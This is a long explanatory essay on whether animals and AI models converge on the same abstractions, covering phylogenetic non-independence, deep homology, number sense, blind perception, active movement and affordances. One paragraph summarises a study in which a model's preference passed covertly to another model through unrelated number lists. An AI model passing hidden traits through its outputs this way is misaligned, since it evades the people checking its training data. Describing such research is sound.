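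The choice of measure matters here too. On small molecules, pairs of models that agreed about neighbours also tended to agree about the overall arrangement, unlike in the galaxy study. But agreement about neighbours was lower on unfamiliar molecules than on familiar materials, while agreement about the overall arrangement was higher. High overall agreement could therefore mean either that two models have both learned what matters about the molecules or that neither has. Checking how well they perform is one way to tell which.

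### What survives a change of instrument

As with the animals' senses, models trained on data from different instruments can share an abstraction only if both instruments record its effects. The pattern of bonds in a molecule meets this condition, since one can recover it from either a string or a set of atomic positions. The way a flexible molecule is bent does not, because the string leaves it out. A galaxy's stellar mass and star formation affect both its picture and its spectrum, but the layout of its spiral arms is visible in a picture and mostly lost in a spectrum that combines light from the whole galaxy.

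The evidence for shared abstractions is best for the bonding of small molecules, because separately trained models agreed fairly strongly about these molecules and there is a clear reason to expect this. Stellar mass, redshift and star formation carry over from one telescope to another when the model stays the same. It is less certain that they also carry over to a separately trained spectral model, since the overlap was small and colour could explain some of it.

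Neither study tested number or solid objects, the categories that animal research has examined most. Mass and redshift are continuous quantities, and a model can encode them without dividing the world into separate objects. The results support the general idea that different instruments can lead to the same summary, but they do not show that a model trained on sonar would represent an object the way a model trained on camera images does.

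Most research on convergence uses data much closer to human experience than instrument readings are. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence from vision, language, speech, combinations of these, and neuroscience. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) warn that such models might share structure because people produce all their data under human conditions on Earth. This objection applies less to spectra of distant galaxies than to captions, although people still built the telescopes and chose where to point them.

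Sonar and touch would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train one model on echoes from a set of objects and another on readings from a robot's fingertips, without labels or paired examples. They could then remove the directions that encode size or shape from both models and see whether agreement between the models falls more than when they remove random directions. Both models would have to be good at predicting something about the objects, such as whether an object would fit through a gap, to rule out agreement that comes from missing the same information.

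## Shared ancestry and shared training data

If a sonar model and a touch model agreed about a set of objects, the cause might be the objects themselves or the software that the same laboratory used to build both models. Similarly, if ten species of duck prefer to join larger groups because they inherited the preference from one ancestor, they did not each evolve a sense of number independently. Agreement between related cases is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated ones, and a simple formula can show how much weaker.

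### Counting related cases

Biologists often test whether two traits, such as brain size and body size, are correlated by plotting one point for each species. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that the usual statistical tests treat these points as independent, although related species inherit many of the same traits from a common ancestor. He imagined eight species in four pairs of close relatives. The two species in each pair have similar brain and body sizes because they were recently a single species, so the eight points provide little more information than four.

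In his worst case, 40 species belong to two groups of 20 close relatives, and the groups happen to differ in two traits. A standard test finds a significant link between the traits, although neither group shows one on its own. The plot has closer to 3 independent points than 40. Choosing species at random does not fix this. If two ancestors each leave 100 nearly identical descendants, a random sample of 50 descendants still provides only about two independent data points.

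When every pair of cases has the same correlation *r*, the average of *n* cases has a variance 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would have if the cases were independent. The *n* cases are therefore worth only

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Suppose that each independent case favours a hypothesis by 3 to 1, meaning that the result is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true. The odds from independent cases multiply, so ten of them give 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. Ten cases with a correlation of 0.8 amount to about 1.2 independent ones, which give only about 4 to 1.

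| Correlation between cases | Ten cases amount to | Odds from ten cases | A hundred cases amount to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59,000 to 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 320 to 1 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 19 to 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 4 to 1 | 1.2 |

These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured *r* for the categories that animals or AI models share, and in a real family tree some pairs are much more closely related than others. But the last column shows that a long list of species or models can be weaker evidence than it looks, because however many are added, they never amount to more than 1/*r* independent cases.

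The correlation that matters here is the tendency of cases to agree for reasons other than the hypothesis. If monkeys and crows both represent number because number is useful to any animal, their agreement is the evidence and there is no reason to discount it. Felsenstein allowed one exception on similar grounds, counting relatives as separate cases if a trait responds almost at once to present conditions, so that its history has no effect. Number sense would qualify if every species soon gained it when it was needed and soon lost it when it wasn't. Felsenstein doubted that traits often behave this way, and asked biologists who assume they do to say so.

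### Old genes in new organs

Common ancestry can help explain a trait that two lineages share even when their ancestor did not have it. Vertebrates and insects evolved legs separately, yet similar systems of genes organise the legs of both, more than 500 million years after the lineages split. Shubin, Tabin and Carroll (1997), in *Fossils, genes and the evolution of animal limbs*, suggested that a common ancestor already had such a system and that each lineage later used it in its own limbs. Biologists use the term deep homology for cases like this, in which organs that evolved independently develop with the help of genes inherited from a common ancestor.

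Eyes are the best-known example. A gene called *Pax6* helps control the development of both the single-lens eyes of vertebrates and the compound eyes of insects. *Primer and interviews* describes how researchers activated the mouse version in the wrong tissue of a developing fruit fly, and the fly grew extra eye parts there. The parts were facets of a fly's eye, so the mouse gene had triggered the fly's own programme for building eyes. According to *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, *Pax6* is older than the eyes of either lineage, and each lineage must have started using it for eye development separately.

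Squid and octopuses have camera-like eyes similar to those of vertebrates, although their last common ancestor had no eye that could form an image. The two designs differ, as one would expect if they evolved separately. In vertebrates, light crosses several layers of cells before it reaches the receptors, whereas in squid it reaches them directly. Yet *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that more than 60 per cent of the gene transcripts in an octopus's eye have counterparts in the eyes of vertebrates. From their own comparison of squid, vertebrate and arthropod cells, Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues suggest that the common ancestor's simple eye may already have had two types of photoreceptor and two populations of neurons, so both camera eyes may have evolved from parts that already existed.

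Inherited genes do not always explain so much. Eyes have evolved at least nine times among the cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish. Picciani, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared three lineages that evolved eyes separately in *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression*, and found that gene activity in the tissues with eyes was mostly specific to each lineage.

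Even when two lineages use the same genes, they may not have inherited that use from a shared ancestor. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, simulated lineages that each had 50 regulatory genes, whose activity levels together determined an organ's traits. Each trait under selection acts like an equation that the 50 activity levels must satisfy. Endless combinations of levels will satisfy 5 such equations, but at most one will satisfy 50. When selection acted on many traits, lineages that began with very different activity levels ended up with similar ones, though they stayed more different when the genes' effects could also evolve.

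This is close to the argument that having many tasks makes AI models converge. It also means that finding the same machinery in two animals does not show whether they inherited it or had few alternatives. But every simulated lineage had the same 50 genes to work with, so the simulation shows how shared genes can produce the same result twice, not what would happen with different genes.

### How many times did number sense evolve?

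Crows and monkeys both have number neurons, although their lineages separated about 320 million years ago. This is weaker evidence for a shared category than it looks, because both may have inherited the ability to discriminate number. Fish, amphibians and reptiles can also do so, and the simplest explanation is that an early vertebrate had the ability and passed it on. That explanation could still be wrong, because, as Felsenstein warned, a reconstruction that assumes as few changes as possible will count two parallel changes in sister lineages as one change in their ancestor.

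*Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense* (Zanon, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as still open. As evidence for separate origins, it cites large differences between mammals, birds and fish in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that represents number in all three. Nieder's *The Evolutionary History of Brains for Numbers* also argues that the pallium became a key area for number independently in each group. But all three groups inherited the pallium itself, so this could resemble the history of *Pax6*, with each lineage adapting an inherited part to a new use.

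Recent work on brain cells supports a mixture of old cell types and new circuits. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025) reports on studies that followed brain circuits from the embryo to the adult using single-cell RNA sequencing, which identifies cell types by the genes they use. The studies suggest that birds and mammals evolved the circuits behind complex cognition separately, although the circuits are surprisingly alike. According to *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, most types of inhibitory neuron are the same across mammals, birds and reptiles, but the pallium's glutamatergic neurons, which excite other cells, have diverged.

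Crows and monkeys therefore probably count as more than one independent case but less than two. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the formula gives 1.3. Even if both lineages inherited the ability, they kept it while their brains changed greatly, which suggests that it remained useful. But this doesn't show whether a learner would discover number without a head start, which is the more important question for AI.

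Insects and cephalopods are the best candidates for an independent origin of number sense, because their ancestors split from those of vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. The animals that respond to number (monkeys, crows, pigeons, chicks, several fish, bees, flies, snails and squid) fall into only three major branches: vertebrates, arthropods and molluscs. Arthropods and molluscs are more closely related to each other than to vertebrates. The evidence is also weakest in these two branches, where an origin independent of vertebrates is most likely. Some bees that seemed to use number were relying on other visual cues, and the results from snails were limited.

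Artificial networks offer another way to judge how easily number sense could arise. *Once upon a time there was complex numerical estimation* (Agrillo, 2012) discusses a network that learned from unlabelled images and could estimate number with as few as 35 units in its deepest layer. If so few units are enough, insects have more than enough neurons for the ability, and several lineages could have evolved it independently.

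Agrillo proposed building a network for each species, matched to its number of sensory and internal neurons. He argued that similar ways of detecting number across the networks would favour a common origin, while different ways would favour convergence. But simulations by Jiang and colleagues show that separate lineages can also arrive at similar solutions when few others work, which is a problem for this test. The network is more useful as evidence that number is easy to learn, since it has no animal ancestors. It still has some connection to animals, because it relied on local contrast filters, which resemble cells early in the visual system.

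### Lineages of AI models

Many language models learn from overlapping copies of the web, and nearly all use the same basic architecture, the transformer. Developers also often make a new model by further training an existing one, called the base model. Two models with different names and makers can therefore share most of their history.

In comparisons between images and text, the two also share a source, because people usually wrote the captions while looking at the pictures. The 204 pairs of models in the best-known comparison are not independent. They combine 17 image models, all vision transformers, with 12 language models from three families, so each model appears in many pairs.

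The 59 entries in Edamadaka and colleagues' study of scientific models show how related models can inflate a count. Nine entries come from three language models, each tested with three kinds of prompt. One of the three, listed as DeepSeek R1, is a version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to imitate its own R1 model.

Edamadaka and colleagues also drew a family tree of the models, placing two models close together if they represented matter in similar ways. The tree grouped models first by training data, then by how they handle rotated structures, and only then by architecture. MACE-OFF, which was trained on small molecules, was far from MACE-MP, which has a very similar architecture but was trained on materials. An eSEN model was closer to a model with a different architecture trained on the same data than to an eSEN model trained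 on other data. For the unfamiliar molecules, architecture mattered more than data, so which models are most similar can depend on the inputs used to compare them.

The tree cannot be used to correct for common origin, because the researchers built it from the similarities that need explaining. Felsenstein warned biologists about the same circularity. With AI models, one could avoid it by using records of each model's training data, base model and design. Developers of scientific models often publish these records, but the companies behind the most capable language models usually don't.

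A common base model can connect two models in ways that are hard to see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) made a language model prefer owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists contained nothing about them. This generally worked only if both models started from the same base model. Related models can evidently share an internal code that unrelated models do not, and this code could raise their representational alignment without reflecting any structure in the world.

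### One colour layout from text and photographs

The colour experiment by Huh and colleagues seems at first to avoid the problem of common origin, because text and pixels are different kinds of data. For the pixels, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and measured how often colours occurred within four pixels of one another in a sample of 300,000. They sorted the colours into the cells of a grid and treated each cell only as a label, so the calculation could not use the numerical distance between two colours. They counted two colours as similar if the pair occurred together more often than chance would predict.

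For the text, the study used 20 colour words that 51 participants had used to name 330 colour samples. It put each word into three short sentences, such as "The color of this thing is [word]", and averaged the vectors that a language model produced for them. It did this with two models, one trained to predict missing words and the other trained further to tell sentences apart.

The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn each set of dissimilarities into a three-dimensional map, then rotated, resized and, if necessary, mirrored each map to fit CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look roughly equally different to people. The maps from photographs and from text both resembled the human one.

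The result supports the idea that a learner can work out which things are similar from which ones occur together. Neighbouring points in a scene often belong to the same surface, where the colour changes only gradually, so similar colours tend to appear next to each other. This is a fact about the world, and a camera with any set of filters could detect it.

But all three maps also depend on human eyes. CIELAB is based on human colour judgements, and sighted people wrote the text. Camera makers choose red, green and blue filters so that photographs look right to human viewers, so an ordinary camera would miss the difference between eastern and western poppies, as people do. The match between the maps therefore shows that two different records preserve the human arrangement of colours, but not that the world favours that arrangement.

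Images from a camera that recorded ultraviolet, blue and green light would distinguish between these explanations. If the same calculation gave a map like CIELAB, the arrangement would depend little on human receptors. If it gave a map that matched how honeybees confuse colours, that would support both the co-occurrence theory and the view that each kind of sensor leads to its own colour space. The second result seems far more likely, because the two sensors merge different colours.

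### People blind from birth

Studying people born blind in some ways reverses that experiment. They lack the sense through which others learn about colour, but they share ancestors and languages with sighted people. Either language or ancestry could explain why the two groups agree about colour, but where they disagree, sharing both was not enough to produce agreement.

Language can convey at least a rough arrangement of colours. In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, Gloria Marmor (1978) asked people to judge how similar pairs of colour names were. The judgements of people blind from early in life formed an approximate colour circle, with related colours next to each other.

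Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, found that people with red-green colour blindness arranged the names of colours much as other people do, but placed reds and greens closer together when they judged the colours themselves. A test that used only words would have missed the difference in their eyes, and could also miss how a model that learns about colour from text differs from people who see it.

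Knowing how colours relate is different from knowing what colour things are. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to sort or order animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially about everything except colour.

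This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance mainly by remembering what others tell them, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to describe. Kim and colleagues suggest that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can infer much about its shape and texture, but little about its colour.

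Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) found a similar division in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more reliably than two cars. They gave similar reasons for this and made similar predictions about invented objects. The two groups were more alike in their general understanding of what colour depends on than in their knowledge of particular colours.

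The agreement is again on coarse structure but not on every detail. However, the blind participants, like deaf-blind people who learn a language, had help from people who already had the concepts.

Shared ancestry plays a larger role in the brain's organisation. In sighted people, different parts of the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, respond most to different categories. Job van den Hurk, Marc Van Baelen and Hans Op de Beeck (2017) tested whether this depends on sight in *Development of Visual Category Selectivity in Ventral Visual Cortex Does Not Require Visual Experience*. They scanned the brains of 14 people blind from birth while playing them sounds associated with faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Each category produced a distinct pattern of activity in this region. The patterns were similar enough to those of sighted people looking at pictures that a classifier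 trained on one group could identify the categories in the other. The result also held for participants born without eyes.

Two brains can therefore share a layout of categories even if only one has ever received visual input. Inherited connections could explain this, since they might link the same patch of cortex to the same systems for movement, speech or social life in blind and sighted people. Experience could also explain it, because blind people hear voices and touch objects. An AI model trained on sound would have no inherited connections to build on.

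Inheritance alone does not seem to be enough for every category. *Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation* (Michael Arcaro, Peter Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes macaques raised without ever seeing faces. These monkeys did not develop the usual face-selective areas, but they did develop areas that responded to hands, which they saw constantly. Because they had the same ancestry as other macaques, the missing areas show what visual experience contributed.

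### Separating the world from a common source

The simplest control for shared training data is to divide a collection and give each model a different part. Zahra Kadkhodaie, Florentin Guth and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*. They trained two networks to remove noise from photographs of faces, with no photographs in common between the two training sets. Such a network can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. When the training sets were small, each network reproduced pictures from its own set, but with 100,000 photographs each, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly the same new face.

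The networks had no training examples in common, so to agree they must have learned something general about the photographs. But they had the same architecture, and all the photographs came from one collection of celebrity portraits, which its makers had cropped and aligned in the same way. Separate training sets drawn from one collection still share the choices its makers made in selecting and preparing the pictures.

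Training the networks on two different image collections is a stricter control. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment that joined the early layers of a network trained on ImageNet, mainly pictures of objects, to the later layers of one trained on Places, a collection of scenes. After the researchers trained a simple connecting layer, the combined network still worked well. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones, perhaps because they detect edges and other features found in almost any photograph. This suggests that the agreement is weaker for the more abstract features that matter most here. Both collections also consist of photographs that people took and chose to share.

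Changing the data and the architecture separately can show which matters more to the agreement between models, as it did for eSEN. An untrained network is also a useful baseline, as it was in the work on number, because any agreement it shows must come from its design.

Shared mistakes can also reveal a common source. Two students who make the same odd mistake probably copied, whereas they could easily reach the same right answer independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Shared training data could explain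 these similarities, although some wrong answers are also more tempting than others.

The most direct control is to change the structure of the world that the models learn from. The experiment with artificial languages did this by varying how many levels of rules the languages shared. The networks agreed more when the languages shared more levels. Shared examples cannot explain this increase, and neither can a shared architecture, since the architecture was the same throughout.

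Felsenstein's method for comparing related species suggests how to extend this approach to real sensors. He compared the differences between relatives instead of the species themselves. The difference between two seal species depends only on what happened after their lineages split, and the same is true of two bat species. The two differences are therefore independent, even though seals and bats share an ancestor.

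An equivalent experiment with AI would train models in pairs. Both models in a pair would have the same architecture, sensor and amount of data, but one would learn from recordings of solid objects and the other from recordings of the same parts moving separately. Only the first model should develop an abstraction for solid objects if the world's structure produces it, but both should if the architecture or training method does. Different pairs could use cameras, sonar or touch. If chance alone determined which model in each pair represented objects better, the model trained on solid objects would do better in all of ten pairs only about once in a thousand attempts.

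## Whether the body and action change categories

Animals push, climb and eat solid objects, while a model trained only on recordings of those objects never acts on them. If action shapes categories, such a model might lack some categories that animals share, however good its sensors are.

Whether action changes an animal's categories is hard to test because moving also changes what the animal senses. If someone who walks around a chair learns its shape better than someone who looks at it from one spot, the extra views may fully explain the difference, and a film of the same views might have worked just as well. To show that action has an effect of its own, an experimenter has to give two animals the same input and let only one control the movement. Testing the effect of goals requires a similar comparison between two animals with the same senses and surroundings but different things to gain.

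### A kitten that walked and a kitten that rode

Richard Held, who much later led the study of newly sighted patients in India, ran an experiment close to this design with Alan Hein in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked while the other rode in a small carrier, which a mechanical linkage moved in step with the first kitten so that both saw much the same scene.

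Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reports that the carried kittens showed no sign of distinguishing the two sides. But after two days of moving freely in the light, they too avoided the drop.

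Later experiments showed that the problem was quite specific. In one, kittens used one eye while they walked and the other while they rode. They avoided the cliff when they looked with the eye they had used for walking but failed with the other, so a general fear of moving could not explain the failure. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* describes another experiment, in which kittens grew up with collars that stopped them from watching their paws move independently. They still stretched out their paws normally towards an approaching surface, but could not guide a paw to a target by sight.

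Other researchers had difficulty replicating the original result, and one team suggested that the carried kittens had done worse because they paid less attention. The team tested kittens that couldn't walk around, giving some of them toy racing cars to watch and letting others start a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups later distinguished the two sides of the cliff, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing to hold their attention did not. Attention could also explain the result of the experiment with one eye at a time, if a kitten paid less attention while it rode.

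The carried kittens were not entirely passive either. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, point out that the kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and so could learn how those movements changed what they saw. The researchers also mention a simpler explanation of the original result: the carried kittens could see the drop but had not learned to connect what they saw with how they moved their legs. The kittens' recovery within two days fits this explanation. If it is right, being carried had little effect on how the kittens divided up space and mainly affected their ability to act on what they saw.

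Held found a similar difference in adults who wore prisms that shifted their view to one side. They adjusted if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair or if they drove the wheelchair themselves. Here too, some later studies found no difference between active and passive movement, and a few found that people could adjust without moving at all. According to Bermejo and colleagues, researchers eventually agreed that active movement could help but was not essential.

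### Mice that controlled what they saw

Virtual reality allows closer control over what two animals see. Attinger (2018), in *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex*, describes mice that grew up in darkness except for six two-hour sessions in a virtual corridor. Each mouse could run on a ball while its head was held still. The two mice in each pair saw the same view of the corridor on their screens, but only one mouse's running moved it.

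The researchers then let every mouse control the corridor and occasionally froze the picture for a second while the mouse ran. In mice that had always had control, about 38 per cent of the excitatory neurons recorded in the primary visual cortex responded to the freeze, compared with 20 per cent in their partners. When the mice stood still and watched a replay, the same freeze produced almost no average response in the first group, while the partners responded about as much as they had when running. Neurons in the two groups reacted similarly when the mouse began to run and when the scene began to move, so both vision and the signals from running had developed in the partners. Their neurons lacked a response that depended on the relation between running and the movement of the scene.

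That relation helps a mouse tell motion it causes from motion in the world, a distinction almost any moving animal could use. But the experiment doesn't show that control was essential, because, as Froese and Ortiz-Garin note, the partners lacked both control and a regular connection between running and seeing.

The theory of learning from co-occurrence predicts the same result without giving control a special role. Suppose a mouse runs half the time and the scene moves exactly when it runs. Running and scene movement then occur together half the time, twice as often as expected by chance, so their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If its partner also runs half the time but at unrelated moments, the two occur together a quarter of the time, as expected by chance, and the value is 0. The mice had the same visual input, but each brain also received signals about its own body's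 movements, so sight and movement occurred together differently in each mouse.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to keep that connection the same for both members of a pair. They had 35 pairs of blindfolded people hold devices that turned distance from an object into vibration. Each pair's devices were fixed to a single sliding bar. One person moved the bar while the other's hand rested on it, so their hands travelled the same distance and felt the same vibrations. The two people had to judge which of two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres across, was wider. They found no evidence that controlling the bar helped.

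However, this was a weak test of control, because participants were told to slide the bar sideways at a constant speed, which left them little to control. Several also said they had relied on strategies that did not involve perceiving space. And testing adults who have been moving and touching things for twenty years cannot show whether a learner needs control to form a category in the first place.

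### Finding a shape by swimming around it

Electric fish show how much movement can contribute just by improving the input. An elephantnose fish can judge an object's distance, but not the object's three-dimensional shape, from a single electric image, which is the pattern of distortion the object causes in the electric field at the fish's skin. The image changes with the part of the body it falls on, and nothing focuses it as a lens would, so objects of different shapes can produce similar images. But as the fish moves, the image slides across its skin and changes in a way that depends on the object's shape.

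In *Weakly electric fish use self-generated motion to discriminate object shape* (2023), Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera trained six fish to choose a sausage-shaped piece of aluminium over a cube or sphere of similar volume. They then narrowed the space in front of the objects with mesh barriers, which let the electric field through.

| Space between barriers | Correct choices | Average time to choose |
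|---|---|---|
| 15.9 cm | 94% | 6.9 seconds |
| 12.7 cm | 91% | 6.7 seconds |
| 9.5 cm | 82% | 9.3 seconds |
| 6.3 cm | 71% | 26.2 seconds |

In the narrowest space, the fish could do little more than move back and forth. They took nearly four times as long as in the widest space, and moved between the two objects more often before choosing. They seem to have made up for poorer scans by making more of them.

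Because the barriers also limited the fish's views of each object, the experiment cannot show that movement helps in any way other than by improving the input. A stricter test would move the object past a stationary fish so that its skin received the same sequence of images as when it swam. If the fish then failed, it would presumably need signals about its own movements to interpret the sequence, since an image sliding across the skin could result from either the object's movement or the fish's.

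Even if movement helps only through the input it provides, it can make different senses more alike in what they convey, which matters for whether animals with those senses can share categories. An eye can pick up an outline at a glance, while the electric sense needs a series of images, but both can provide information about shape. Animals also move to judge distance. Mice and praying mantises move their heads, and electric fish swim back and forth, because nearer objects shift more as the animal moves.

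### From a seen number to a number of pecks

A category can also link perception to action. Kirschhock and Nieder trained two crows to look at one to five dots, or at a numeral for one of those numbers, then peck that many times and peck a separate symbol to show they had finished. The researchers varied the timing so that the crows could not succeed by pecking for a fixed period. The birds produced the right number on 75 and 72 per cent of trials. Most errors were off by one, and the birds were less precise with larger numbers, as they are when they judge number by sight.

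During the second or so between the display and the first peck, 80 of 339 neurons responded to the number, whether the crow had seen dots or a numeral. A classifier trained to read the number from dot trials was right 49 per cent of the time on numeral trials, where chance was 20 per cent. This code is fairly abstract, since dots and numerals have little in common visually and neither looks like a series of pecks.

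The crows' mistakes suggest that the neurons' activity was related to the coming pecks and not only to the number the crow had seen. Activity before the first peck predicted better than chance whether a crow would peck too few times, too many times or correctly. The evidence from neurons with a preferred number is less consistent. When a crow made one peck too many and so produced a neuron's preferred number, the neuron fired more than it did when the crow correctly produced the smaller number. When the crow made one peck too few, the corresponding difference was not reliable.

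These results show that a crow can use one code to connect what it sees with what it is about to do. Acting need not have created the category, though, since some neurons in crows with no number training, and in chicks that have only watched displays, already respond to number. The training may have given an existing category a new use. It also rewarded the crows for treating three dots, the numeral 3 and three pecks as equivalent, so, as with the earlier number experiments, they might not have linked them without the training.

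### What a thing lets an animal do

The American psychologist James Gibson argued that animals perceive what he called affordances, meaning what an object or surface lets a particular animal do. The surface of a pond can support an insect but not a horse. Two animals with identical eyes but different bodies could therefore need different categories.

In *Perceiving Affordances*, William Warren (1984) had short and tall people judge which steps they could climb without using their hands. Both groups put the limit at about 0.88 of their leg length, which is 62 centimetres for someone with 70-centimetre legs and 79 centimetres for someone with 90-centimetre legs. A 70-centimetre step is therefore climbable for the second person but not for the first. They disagree about which steps are climbable, but they share an abstraction because both compare the height of the step with the length of their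 legs.

According to Bermejo and colleagues, the infant-movement researcher Karen Adolph found that babies who have learned to avoid risky drops while crawling do not automatically avoid them once they start to walk. They have to relearn which surfaces they can cross safely. A toddler's eyes are much the same as they were a week earlier, so the change comes from the new way of moving and the different views and sensations it produces.

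An animal might still learn an affordance without acting. James Gibson thought passive movement should be enough to reveal the regularities that perception relies on, although moving voluntarily might help direct attention. Eleanor Gibson, his wife, who studied how perception develops, gave action a larger role, citing the carousel kittens as evidence that an animal must guide its own body across a surface to learn what the surface allows.

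Some image models have difficulty with this kind of category. *Representation of Locomotive Action Affordances in Human Behavior, Brains, and Deep Neural Networks* (Clemens Bartnik, Christina Sartzetaki and colleagues, 2025) compared human judgements, brain scans and artificial networks. People looked at photographs of places and marked which of six ways of moving, such as walking, swimming or climbing, would be possible there. Activity in scene-selective parts of the visual cortex reflected these judgements. The objects, materials and type of place in the picture did not explain this match, and the match did not depend on what people were doing in the scanner.

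Networks trained to name objects or scenes matched people less well on these possibilities for movement than on which objects were present. This may be because the networks had never moved through a place, or because their training had not rewarded them for distinguishing places by how one could cross them. Bartnik and colleagues trained some networks directly on people's answers, and these matched people better although they still had no bodies. So at least part of the gap came from what the networks had been trained to do. None of the networks fully matched people, and it is unclear whether training on more answers would have closed the remaining gap or whether that depends on having a body.

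### Two players on one board

A simple game separates the effect of goals from that of the senses. The board is a six-by-six grid of pixels, each randomly black or white at the start. A player sees the whole board and can move a cursor and flip the colour of the pixel under it. One player scores for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Another scores for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the central four-by-four square.

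| Region | Pixels | First player wants | Second player wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, on the rim | 10 | black | white |
| Top half, in the centre | 8 | black | black |
| Bottom half, on the rim | 10 | white | white |
| Bottom half, in the centre | 8 | white | black |

The first player needs to know only whether a pixel is in the top or bottom half, and the second only whether it is on the rim or in the centre. Neither category gives information about the other, because 10 of the 18 pixels in each half are on the rim. If each player treats two pixels as alike when it wants them to be the same colour, the first treats 306 of the 630 pairs as alike and the second 310. Both treat 146 pairs as alike, slightly fewer than the 151 expected by chance. The correlation between their similarity spaces is about −0.03, even though the players have the same senses and actions and play on identical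 boards.

A player with enough memory could learn a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels and use neither category.

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis use the game to argue that learners need similar goals, as well as similar sensors, to arrive at the same abstractions. Defenders reply by putting both players on one board. Some of the first player's pixels then keep changing back, and it has to learn about the rim and the centre to predict which ones. The second player has the same reason to learn about the two halves. The players want the same colour for 18 pixels and different colours for the other 18, so a player that understands both goals knows which of its pixels the other won't change.

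The reply is correct for these two players but applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The first player learns about the rim only because the second cares about it, and only if predicting the second is worth the effort. People and honeybees have shared meadows for thousands of years, but people learned what the bees' dances mean only after scientists set out to study them.

The board is also a poor model of the world because its pixels are random, so the colour of one can't be predicted from the colour of others. Only the scoring can make one grouping better than another. Suppose instead that each half usually started out mostly one colour and that a player could see only a few pixels at a time. Dividing the board into halves would then help either player predict the pixels it couldn't see, whatever it scored for. Solid objects are like this second board, because you can predict a lot about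 their hidden parts from a visible one. Goals should therefore have the least effect on categories that help with prediction in general, and the most on those, such as a climbable step, that matter only to someone with a particular body and purpose.

One could test this by changing players' goals gradually and measuring how far their categories move. If the world favours certain abstractions, small changes in goals should mostly leave the categories in place.

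### What text conveys about bodies

Researchers can use language models to test which concepts are harder to learn without a body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had been trained on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also been trained on images. Some ratings were of qualities such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Others were of how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, or through action with a part of the body such as the torso.

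Xu and colleagues judged the models against the level of agreement between one person and another. The two text-only models reached that level in 6 of 14 comparisons on general qualities and in none of 22 on the senses and bodily action. GPT-4 reached it on all seven general qualities, four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of action. When the researchers compared whole arrangements of words, the GPT models were also closest to people on general qualities and furthest from them on action, while the Google models did about equally badly on the senses and on action.

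The models trained on images gave ratings closer to people's on questions related to vision, and on some related to touch. Since images do not record touch directly, the models may have inferred how things feel from how they look. But these models differed from the others in more than their access to images, so this comparison alone cannot show that images caused the improvement.

A poor score on bodily action could mean that a model needs a body, or that people rarely write about which body parts they use. For example, few people would mention that they don't use their torso to smell a flower. The questions also tested how well a model predicts people's experience of a thing, which is different from whether it groups things as people do. People blind from birth, for example, know less than sighted people about the colours of particular things but reason about colour in much the same way.

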